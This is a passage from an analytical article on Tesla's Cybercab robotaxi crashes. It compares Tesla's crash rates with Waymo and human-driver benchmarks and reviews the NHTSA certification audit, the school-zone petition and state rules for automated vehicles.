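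Tesla counts vehicles involved in collisions when it calculates the US average, which may explain most of the difference between the two benchmarks. EVXL writes that Tesla's 229,000-mile figure includes minor unreported collisions. That is doubtful, because Tesla says it builds its average from NHTSA sampling systems, and at least two of those contain only police-reported crashes.

A better approach is to count only the robotaxi crashes that a person would probably have reported. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge the narratives of 2,450 crashes involving automated driving systems against written criteria. About 19% were clearly serious enough for a police report, or about 26% with borderline cases included. IIHS found a similar share in its own study.

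Applying those shares to Tesla's 14 crashes leaves about three that people would have reported. An average car that had one police-reported crash every 250,000 miles would have had 3.2 over 800,000 miles, so the fourfold to eightfold gap disappears in this comparison.

Tesla's cars may still have been worse than human drivers. Jang's sample consists largely of Waymo crashes, and Tesla's may have been more serious. The narratives also leave things out. The company had named a police agency on the form for 512 crashes, yet the model judged 47% of them unreportable. If the true share were 40%, Tesla would have had between five and six reportable crashes, nearly twice the human figure. A safety monitor also sat in nearly all of the cars and may have prevented other crashes. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote around the same time that we don't yet know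 whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, which was the right conclusion for Tesla.

### What a fair comparison looks like

Waymo's published comparison avoids most of these problems and is the best available model for one Tesla could publish. It excludes minor scrapes and counts outcomes that both federal reports and police records capture fairly well, such as injuries and air bag deployments. Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on surface streets and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported.

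Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, including 15.8 million in Austin. These are the results per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo, all cities | Humans, all cities | Waymo, Austin | Humans, Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 2.53 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

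These rates mean Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and air bag crashes than human drivers, and 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. They count every crash, regardless of who was at fault. Human drivers would have had about 860 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about 155. According to Waymo, a September 2026 update took the total past 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones.

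The human benchmark varies between cities. It is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.03 in Phoenix, so a company could make its cars look more than three times safer by comparing them with drivers in the wrong city. Because of this variation, Waymo advises against using a national average.

Waymo does its own analysis, which is a reason for caution, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the identifiers of the federal reports it uses so that others can repeat the work. The peer-reviewed studies cover fewer miles than the latest update. One by Kusano and colleagues in 2025 compared 56.7 million Waymo miles with human benchmarks and also found large reductions, the largest in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

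Other methods also show Waymo doing better than human drivers. Jang reports that IIHS, which doesn't sell robotaxis, found that driverless Waymos were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with people driving new cars, which have better safety equipment, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer cars.

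Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some weaknesses. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also can't match its miles to human miles by time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is a fair test of whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but not of whether Waymo drives better than a careful person.

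Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi with nobody inside can't have an injured passenger. Jang found that 52% of the crashed driverless cars in the study were empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving robotaxis caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised their share to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Some of that is a real safety benefit, but a robotaxi driving empty to its next customer also adds miles that a private car might not have driven.

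### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla's own comparisons need the same scrutiny as the claim that its cars crash four to eight times as often. Fox Business reported that in July 2026 Tesla cited "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 miles driven without a monitor. Tesla's reports to NHTSA show six driverless crashes in May and June alone, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. The distance was also too short to be impressive, because a human driver who averages one police-reported crash per 250,000 to 500,000 miles would have a 22% to 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Those miles were a small part of the 2.5 million paid miles customers had traveled by then, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, so a Tesla employee was there to step in on most of the service's miles.

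Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, from October, is more useful. According to DoNews's summary, it lists no injuries, no air bag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles). Tesla used police data to estimate that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four air bag crashes over the same distance.

Those expectations don't look too high. At Waymo's benchmark rates for human drivers in Austin, we would expect about ten injury crashes and eight air bag crashes over 3.1 million miles. If human drivers would average four air bag crashes over that distance, a fleet no safer than they are would have only about a 2% chance of having none.

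The injury count is harder to accept because Tesla's federal filing for the pothole crash in Dallas records an alleged minor injury with hospital treatment. Waymo's method counts every crash in which a company reports an alleged injury, so Tesla's total under that method would be at least one. One instead of nine would still be a good result, and luck alone would produce a count that low only about 0.1% of the time. More injuries may come to light, as happened with a July 2025 crash that Tesla first reported as property damage. Many of the miles were driven by empty cars, which improves Tesla's figures as it does Waymo's.

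DoNews doesn't explain how Tesla matched human drivers to its own roads and cities. It also lists California among the places covered, which is odd for a driverless total because a human supervises Tesla's rides there. The 3.1 million miles can't include many supervised ones, though, because the figure fits the growth of the driverless fleet. Tesla's driverless cars have probably had fewer injury and air bag crashes per mile than human drivers, but outsiders can't yet check by how much.

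Tesla's figures for ordinary customers' cars are much weaker evidence about robotaxis. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its driver assistance on, compared with about one per 963,000 miles for Tesla drivers without it, according to Gioino. It has also claimed nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to Motorhead. But a supervising human can prevent crashes in these cars, more than half of the Full Self-Driving miles are on highways, and drivers can turn the system off on difficult roads. The crash rates therefore reflect the driver and the choice of road as well as the software. A Cybercab in Austin relies on its software and occasional remote help, and it drives on city streets.

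### Tesla and Waymo under the same reporting rules

Robotaxi companies all report crashes to NHTSA under the same order, so comparing them avoids the problem of which crashes human drivers report to the police. In late 2025, Electrek calculated one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla and one per 98,600 for Waymo, and concluded that Tesla was doing worse even with monitors aboard. But Tesla's figure was based on only four crashes in 250,000 miles. The Poisson range for four crashes gives a rate between one per 24,000 miles and one per 229,000, and Waymo's rate is well within that range. Waymo's total also included crashes from years when companies had to report every contact.

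A comparison under the current rules is less favorable to Tesla. Alvarez lists 46 monthly reports from Waymo for June 2026 and 22 five-day reports submitted in July. Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week that quarter, according to Lambert, or about 16.7 million a month. The 68 reports therefore amount to roughly one per 246,000 miles, with a 95% range of about 190,000 to 320,000. Tesla's driverless fleet had one per 83,000 miles, and the upper end of its range is 130,000. Tesla reported about three times as many crashes per mile as Waymo.

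This estimate is rough because some of the five-day reports may concern crashes in July, some Waymo reports may be duplicates or involve cars with a test driver, and the two companies drive in different cities. But removing duplicates or test cars would lower Waymo's rate and widen the gap. Tesla's September figure is more encouraging. Six crashes in about 1 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 76,000 miles to one per 450,000, so a fleet with Waymo's crash rate could have had the same result.

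The injury data don't show whether Tesla's injury crash rate is higher or lower than Waymo's. If the Dallas case was the only injury among Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, Tesla had 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.71. But a single injury crash is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles.

Raw incident totals are misleading because they don't account for miles driven. Claims Journal reported in early 2026 that Waymo had had about 50 incidents in Austin since June 2025, compared with 14 for Tesla. But Waymo drove about 9.4 million miles in the city between October 2025 and March 2026 alone, more than eleven times Tesla's estimated total for its first seven months.

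### Who hit whom

Many of Tesla's Model Y crashes were not the robotaxi's fault. Alvarez reports that the 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026 happened at an average of 5.9 mph, and that in several of them another vehicle rear-ended a stopped Tesla. In others, a city bus clipped a robotaxi's mirror and a motor scooter hit a parked one. Similar crashes happened after the monitors left. In May 2026, a Model Y in Austin was following a construction truck between parked cars when the truck stopped and reversed into it, according to the filing in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15400* (2026). In June, all three driverless crashes apparently involved another driver hitting a robotaxi.

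In June, Tesla robotaxis typically appeared in the federal data because someone else hit them. Alvarez concludes that this is the usual pattern, but it does not hold for every period. In three of the five crashes from December 2025 and January 2026, the robotaxi ran into a fixed object, once at 17 mph. In another, a bus hit or scraped past a stationary Tesla. Remote operators caused a further five of the 43 crashes, and at least two of the four driverless Cybercab crashes involved no other driver.

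Being hit from behind is normal for robotaxis. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 60. The Cybercab's pothole and curb crashes were not serious, but other robotaxis have largely avoided crashes of that kind.

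Fault is harder to judge for two reasons. First, a robotaxi that brakes needlessly would be hit more often. Jang looked at how often the automated cars were stationary when hit from behind and found no sign of needless braking, but this test is indirect. Second, the companies write the crash narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had done the hitting, but the language model identified only seven of them from the narratives. Tesla's account of a crash could mislead a reader in the same way.

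A comparison with human drivers should include crashes that weren't the Cybercab's fault. Human drivers also get rear-ended at red lights, and the benchmarks include those crashes. Removing them from Tesla's total but not from the human one would make the cars look safer than they are. Waymo includes them in both totals when it compares its cars with human drivers.

### How many crash-free miles would be enough?

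The statistical rule of three shows how far a fleet must drive without a crash to demonstrate that its crash rate is below a benchmark. If λ crashes are expected, the Poisson probability of having none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. If a fleet has had no crashes in n miles, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ n crashes per mile.

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Miles needed without one |
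|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash (national) | 1 per 500,000 miles | 1.5 million |
| Any reported injury (Austin) | 3.35 per million miles | 0.9 million |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle (Austin) | 2.53 per million miles | 1.2 million |
| Serious injury or death (Austin) | 0.17 per million miles | 18 million |

These are minimum distances, and even a car safer than the benchmark could easily have an event before covering them. The chance of covering the required distance without an event would be only 22% for a car with half the benchmark rate and 55% for one with a rate 80% lower, roughly Waymo's level for injuries.

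The driverless Cybercabs apparently had no injury crashes in September, so the mileage in the injury row is the one they could reach first. They could have reached it by the end of that month only if they drove nearly all of the roughly 1 million miles that Tesla's driverless cars covered across all cities. They could have reached it by mid-October. Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, and if Cybercabs drove half of them, they would need just over four such weeks. To show that it has a lower injury crash rate than Waymo, the Cybercab would need to drive about 4.3 million miles without an injury crash.

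The Cybercab has already had four reported crashes of any kind, so it needs more miles, and the 3 in the formula becomes about 9.2. It would need about 1.8 million miles with no further crashes to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once per 200,000 miles, the rough human rate when unreported crashes are included. Each additional crash would raise the requirement.

Serious-injury rates will take the longest to compare. Lambert puts Tesla's best week up to mid-October at 558,000 miles. At that pace, the entire driverless fleet would need about 32 weeks to cover 18 million miles, and the Cybercabs alone would need longer.

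## What have regulators done about the Cybercab?

No regulator appears to have taken public action over the eight crashes. NHTSA had already opened two inquiries involving the Cybercab when the crash reports came out on 16 November 2026, but neither is about crashes. One, audit AQ26002, concerns whether a car without a steering wheel or pedals meets federal safety standards. The other, DP26010, concerns a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

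News coverage since mid-November doesn't mention any new inquiry that cites the eight crashes. NHTSA can question a company about a crash without announcing it, so it may have done more than the public can see.

### How carmakers certify their own cars

American regulators don't approve a new car model before it goes on sale. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and carmakers certify that their vehicles meet them. This is the normal procedure, not a shortcut that Tesla invented, as Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. According to Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, regulators look into a certification only when they believe it might violate the rules.

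Federal law forbids a carmaker to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect.

The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well a car protects people in a crash, but not how well an automated system drives. NHTSA has begun work on standards for that, but for now a robotaxi could meet every federal standard and still drive off curbs. The audit therefore can't show whether the Cybercab drives safely.

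### Tesla's case for a car without pedals

Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards, but the dispute is over which standards apply. Electrek reports that Tesla decided some of them don't apply to a car with no human controls. Tesla has not published its reasoning. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects the company to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that drives itself.

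That argument makes practical sense, because a mirror doesn't help a car that relies on cameras, and a brake pedal is no use if nobody sits in a driving position. Zoox made much the same case for its own robotaxi, saying in a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that mirrors, windshield wipers, a defroster and a foot brake made sense only for vehicles with human drivers.

The legal argument is harder to make because some standards are very specific. FMVSS 135, the braking standard, reads, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." According to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify that a vehicle without a foot-operated brake complies with that provision. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for driverless cars, which suggests that it thinks the requirement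 applies to them now.

Tesla may instead have certified the car with temporary controls attached. The Machine Record reported that Tesla's test Cybercabs in Detroit have temporary steering wheels, so a human can evidently drive at least some of the cars. But federal law prohibits a manufacturer from knowingly disabling equipment that a car needs to meet a standard. If Tesla relied on a temporary brake pedal to certify the car, it would have to explain why it could then remove the pedal and carry passengers.

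Tesla has the difficult task of showing that the pedal rule doesn't apply to the Cybercab, that the company could lawfully remove the pedal, or that the car complies in some way outsiders haven't thought of.

### The exemption that Tesla did not seek

A carmaker can avoid this argument by asking NHTSA for an exemption. Under the main program, Part 555, a manufacturer may sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't fully comply with the standards, according to WardsAuto. Before the Cybercab launched, The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* noted that Tesla had never applied for one.

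Zoox first tried the route that Tesla is now taking. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Zoox certified its robotaxi in 2022 and NHTSA opened an inquiry. After a standoff of about two years, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. NHTSA simplified the application process in 2025 and approved Zoox's request in July 2026, which allowed it to start charging passengers.

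The Zoox case is a bad precedent for Tesla, but not a decisive one. Zoox gave up its position before anyone ruled on it, so nobody has settled whether a carmaker can treat these standards as inapplicable.

Tesla probably avoided an exemption because exemptions limit the number of cars. Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs. At the rate Tesla added them to the Texas register in November, it would add 2,500 in about five months. An exemption would have covered the cars Tesla has registered so far, but it would soon have restricted the company's growth.

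### NHTSA is rewriting the standards

The federal government broadly agrees with Tesla that the standards need to change. In a notice made public on 25 June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will drive, according to Transport Topics. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. By September, NHTSA was working on eight sets of changes, including ones for wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors, and hoped to finish them "in the coming months". It said the existing standards remain in force until then.

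Axios suggests Tesla is betting that its reading of the rules will hold up, or that the rules will change before the disagreement matters. The second bet looks reasonable. On an earnings call before the launch, Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, described "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, and called the agency a partner. But when NHTSA announced the audit, Morrison said the agency has to make sure companies follow all of its laws.

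New rules might not completely solve Tesla's problem. A car normally has to meet the standards in force when it was built, so a later rule wouldn't automatically make an earlier certificate correct. The brake proposal also covers only vehicles designed never to have a human operator. Existing rules will still apply to automated vehicles that keep manual controls, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The final wording may determine whether the proposal covers a Cybercab that can take a temporary steering wheel.

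### The certification audit

NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, on 3 September, the day Cybercab service began, and announced it the next day. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, especially how far it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars.

A week later the agency moved from an ordinary inquiry to a legal demand. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), dated 10 September, made 21 requests and required a Tesla officer to confirm the answers under oath. An incomplete or untruthful answer carries the same maximum civil penalty as a crash-reporting violation, about $139 million. Falsifying or withholding information can also lead to up to 15 years in prison.

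Most of the requests concern specific equipment. NHTSA asked, for example, whether the Cybercab has an inside mirror and turn signals that cancel when a steering wheel turns back. It also asked for any evidence that the car fails a standard, even from tests that Tesla considered invalid.

In one request that bears directly on the crashes, NHTSA asked for the conditions in which Tesla allows the Cybercab to operate, including its maximum speed, road types and any time-of-day limits. Outsiders currently have to infer from the driverless cars' routes whether Tesla restricts them to slower roads, and a public answer would help settle the question.

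*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla originally had until 30 September to reply to NHTSA and asked for eight more weeks, but NHTSA gave it until 30 October. NHTSA can read Tesla's full reply, but the public version consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." A passenger could observe a maximum speed or the presence of a mirror, so it is hard to see why either would deserve protection, though some engineering data may well.

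NHTSA had not announced a conclusion to its audit as of early November, when news outlets last reported on its status. The audit doesn't stop Tesla from operating or adding cars.

If NHTSA finds that the car violates a standard, Tesla would normally have to recall it. Because a software update couldn't add a brake pedal, Tesla would probably have to change the hardware, obtain an exemption or persuade NHTSA, as federal law allows, that the violation is inconsequential for safety. It could also challenge the finding in court.

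### The school-zone petition

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a possible safety defect. On 23 September, the agency received a petition about Tesla's 2026 robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs. The petitioner alleges that the cars exceed school-zone speed limits when those limits are in effect. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a review, DP26010, to decide whether to grant the petition.

The evidence so far is thin. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes and no injuries. Three are social media reports that came with the petition, and the fourth, a complaint made directly to NHTSA, may be the petition itself, so all four may come from one person. The petitioner also supplied links to three videos, which could still be persuasive if they show the car's speed and that the school limit was in force.

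The agency again estimates the population at 1,000 vehicles, although this inquiry covers Model Ys as well as Cybercabs. The figure is evidently rough in both files, so a crash rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

NHTSA probably didn't have the reports of the driverless crashes when it opened the petition file, because they weren't due until 15 October. It may already have had some of the test-driver reports, but the petition doesn't concern those cars, which weren't operating as robotaxis.

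The alleged behavior is also very different from the driverless crashes, which all happened at low speed. Speeding past a school can be dangerous without causing a crash, so if NHTSA confirms the allegation, it will have found a problem that doesn't appear in the crash reports.

### From a complaint to a recall

The part of NHTSA that checks compliance with standards handles the audit. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation handles the petition and would normally handle a pattern of crashes too. A vehicle can have a safety defect without breaking any standard, so this office can act on bad driving by an automated system even though no federal standard covers how such systems drive.

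An investigation usually goes through these stages:

1. NHTSA notices a possible defect in complaints or crash reports, or receives a petition. By law it has 120 days to grant or deny a petition, which for DP26010 means until 21 January 2027, though it often takes longer.
2. If the problem seems serious enough, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation. It asks the company for information and tries to establish how common and how dangerous the problem is.
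3. It can then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, with more detailed work and sometimes its own tests.
4. If it concludes that there is a safety defect, it can ask for a recall and ultimately order one. The company can fight the order in court.

Companies can issue a recall at any time, and often do so before the last stage. Once a company decides that its product has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days. A robotaxi recall is often only a software update, which may not require taking the cars to a repair shop.

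### How sixteen Avride crashes led to a recall

The best comparison is Avride, which has offered self-driving rides to the public in Dallas through Uber since 3 December 2025. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 6 May 2026 after receiving reports of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, among a fleet it estimated at 200 vehicles. Only one crash involved an alleged injury, and it was minor.

NHTSA staff watched video of every crash and found the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote in *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", and that some of the driving might have broken traffic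 laws.

An Avride operator was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes. NHTSA therefore doesn't excuse the software when a person is supervising it, and the Cybercab's four crashes with test drivers could contribute to a similar case.

On 19 August, fifteen weeks after the evaluation began, Avride submitted a recall report covering 223 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) described the defect as software that might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The Machine Record lists 31 August as the date by which Avride was to update the whole fleet.

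The repairs had begun long before the investigation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride released three software updates between 5 January and 26 March that resolved the problem on all the affected vehicles. The updates limited the system's sideways maneuvers and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict with other traffic. The recall largely formalized the acknowledgment of a defect that Avride said it had already fixed, but it is still useful to the public because it identifies the defect and the software versions that had it.

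Zoox also updated its robotaxis before filing a recall, because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. It had updated every vehicle by 19 December 2025 and filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) with NHTSA three days later. Tesla could likewise be changing the Cybercab's software now in response to the September crashes, and the public might not find out unless Tesla decided that the old software had a safety defect.

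Avride's recall addresses only part of what NHTSA saw in the videos. It covers sideways movements, but the evaluation also concerns cars that failed to slow for traffic or hit stationary objects ahead of them.

### Do the Cybercab crashes form a similar pattern?

The driverless Cybercab crashes don't yet resemble Avride's. NHTSA could act on those 16 crashes because a few specific driving behaviors recurred, and it could see each of them on video. Only the pothole and curb crashes might share a cause in the Cybercab's own driving, and two minor crashes are weak evidence of a defect, even if no remote operator was involved.

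The test-driver crashes could be more worrying. If the Cybercabs in Lehi and Philadelphia failed to slow for a vehicle ahead, they showed one of the behaviors that NHTSA found in Avride's cars. Unlike outside observers, NHTSA can check this by reading the unredacted narratives and asking for video.

It is also too early to conclude much from the lack of an investigation. NHTSA opened the Avride case five months after public rides began in Dallas. By early December, the public crash data covered only the Cybercab's first month of service.

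Investigations of Tesla's other cars may affect the Cybercab sooner. Condon lists one investigation into crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, including a crash that killed a pedestrian. Another concerns dozens of incidents in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Electrek reports that the visibility investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and that the Cybercab runs very similar software. If NHTSA finds a defect in how that software handles poor visibility, Tesla will have to show that the Cybercab doesn't share it. Such a defect would matter more in the Cybercab because nobody aboard can brake.

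### What the states can do

The federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and states decide who may operate them on their roads. The Texas authorization law, Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025 and lets the Department of Motor Vehicles suspend, revoke or restrict a company's authorization if it finds that the vehicles endanger the public. Texas does not let cities regulate automated vehicles, so Austin can't set its own conditions for the Cybercab.

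Texas does not seem to have suspended Tesla's authorization over the crashes, and the company expanded its Cybercab service there within days of the reports' release. Four slow crashes with no reported injuries would be a weak basis for a suspension.

The federal audit could create a bigger problem for Tesla in Texas, where state law requires a driverless car's automated system to comply with federal law and safety standards. If NHTSA decided that Tesla had wrongly certified the Cybercab, Texas officials would have grounds to ask whether the car still met that requirement.

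Different rules apply to the test cars because a human sits at the wheel. Pennsylvania is the strictest of the three other states where Cybercabs crashed. Act 130, a 2022 law, requires companies to get a certificate from the state transportation department before testing a car with an automated driving system, even with a human driver aboard. Tesla has no Pennsylvania permit, according to Lambert, but the law doesn't cover Level 2 driver assistance. The company can therefore test Cybercabs in Philadelphia as long as the software counts as driver assistance.

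Tesla's choice of category therefore matters for certification as well as crash reporting. If its drivers in Philadelphia were supervising a prototype of the driverless system, Tesla arguably needed a certificate. California had a similar dispute with Uber in December 2016, when the company tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit and argued that it didn't need one because a human was monitoring the cars. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber stopped the tests. Pennsylvania has not publicly challenged Tesla in this way.

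Florida and Utah are more permissive. Both passed laws in 2019 that allow fully automated cars on public roads without a human driver if they meet conditions such as being insured and able to obey traffic laws. Neither law created a special permit for testing with a driver. In Tampa or Lehi, a Cybercab with a steering wheel, a licensed driver and Level 2 assistance faces few legal requirements beyond those for any other car, and local police would normally handle a crash.
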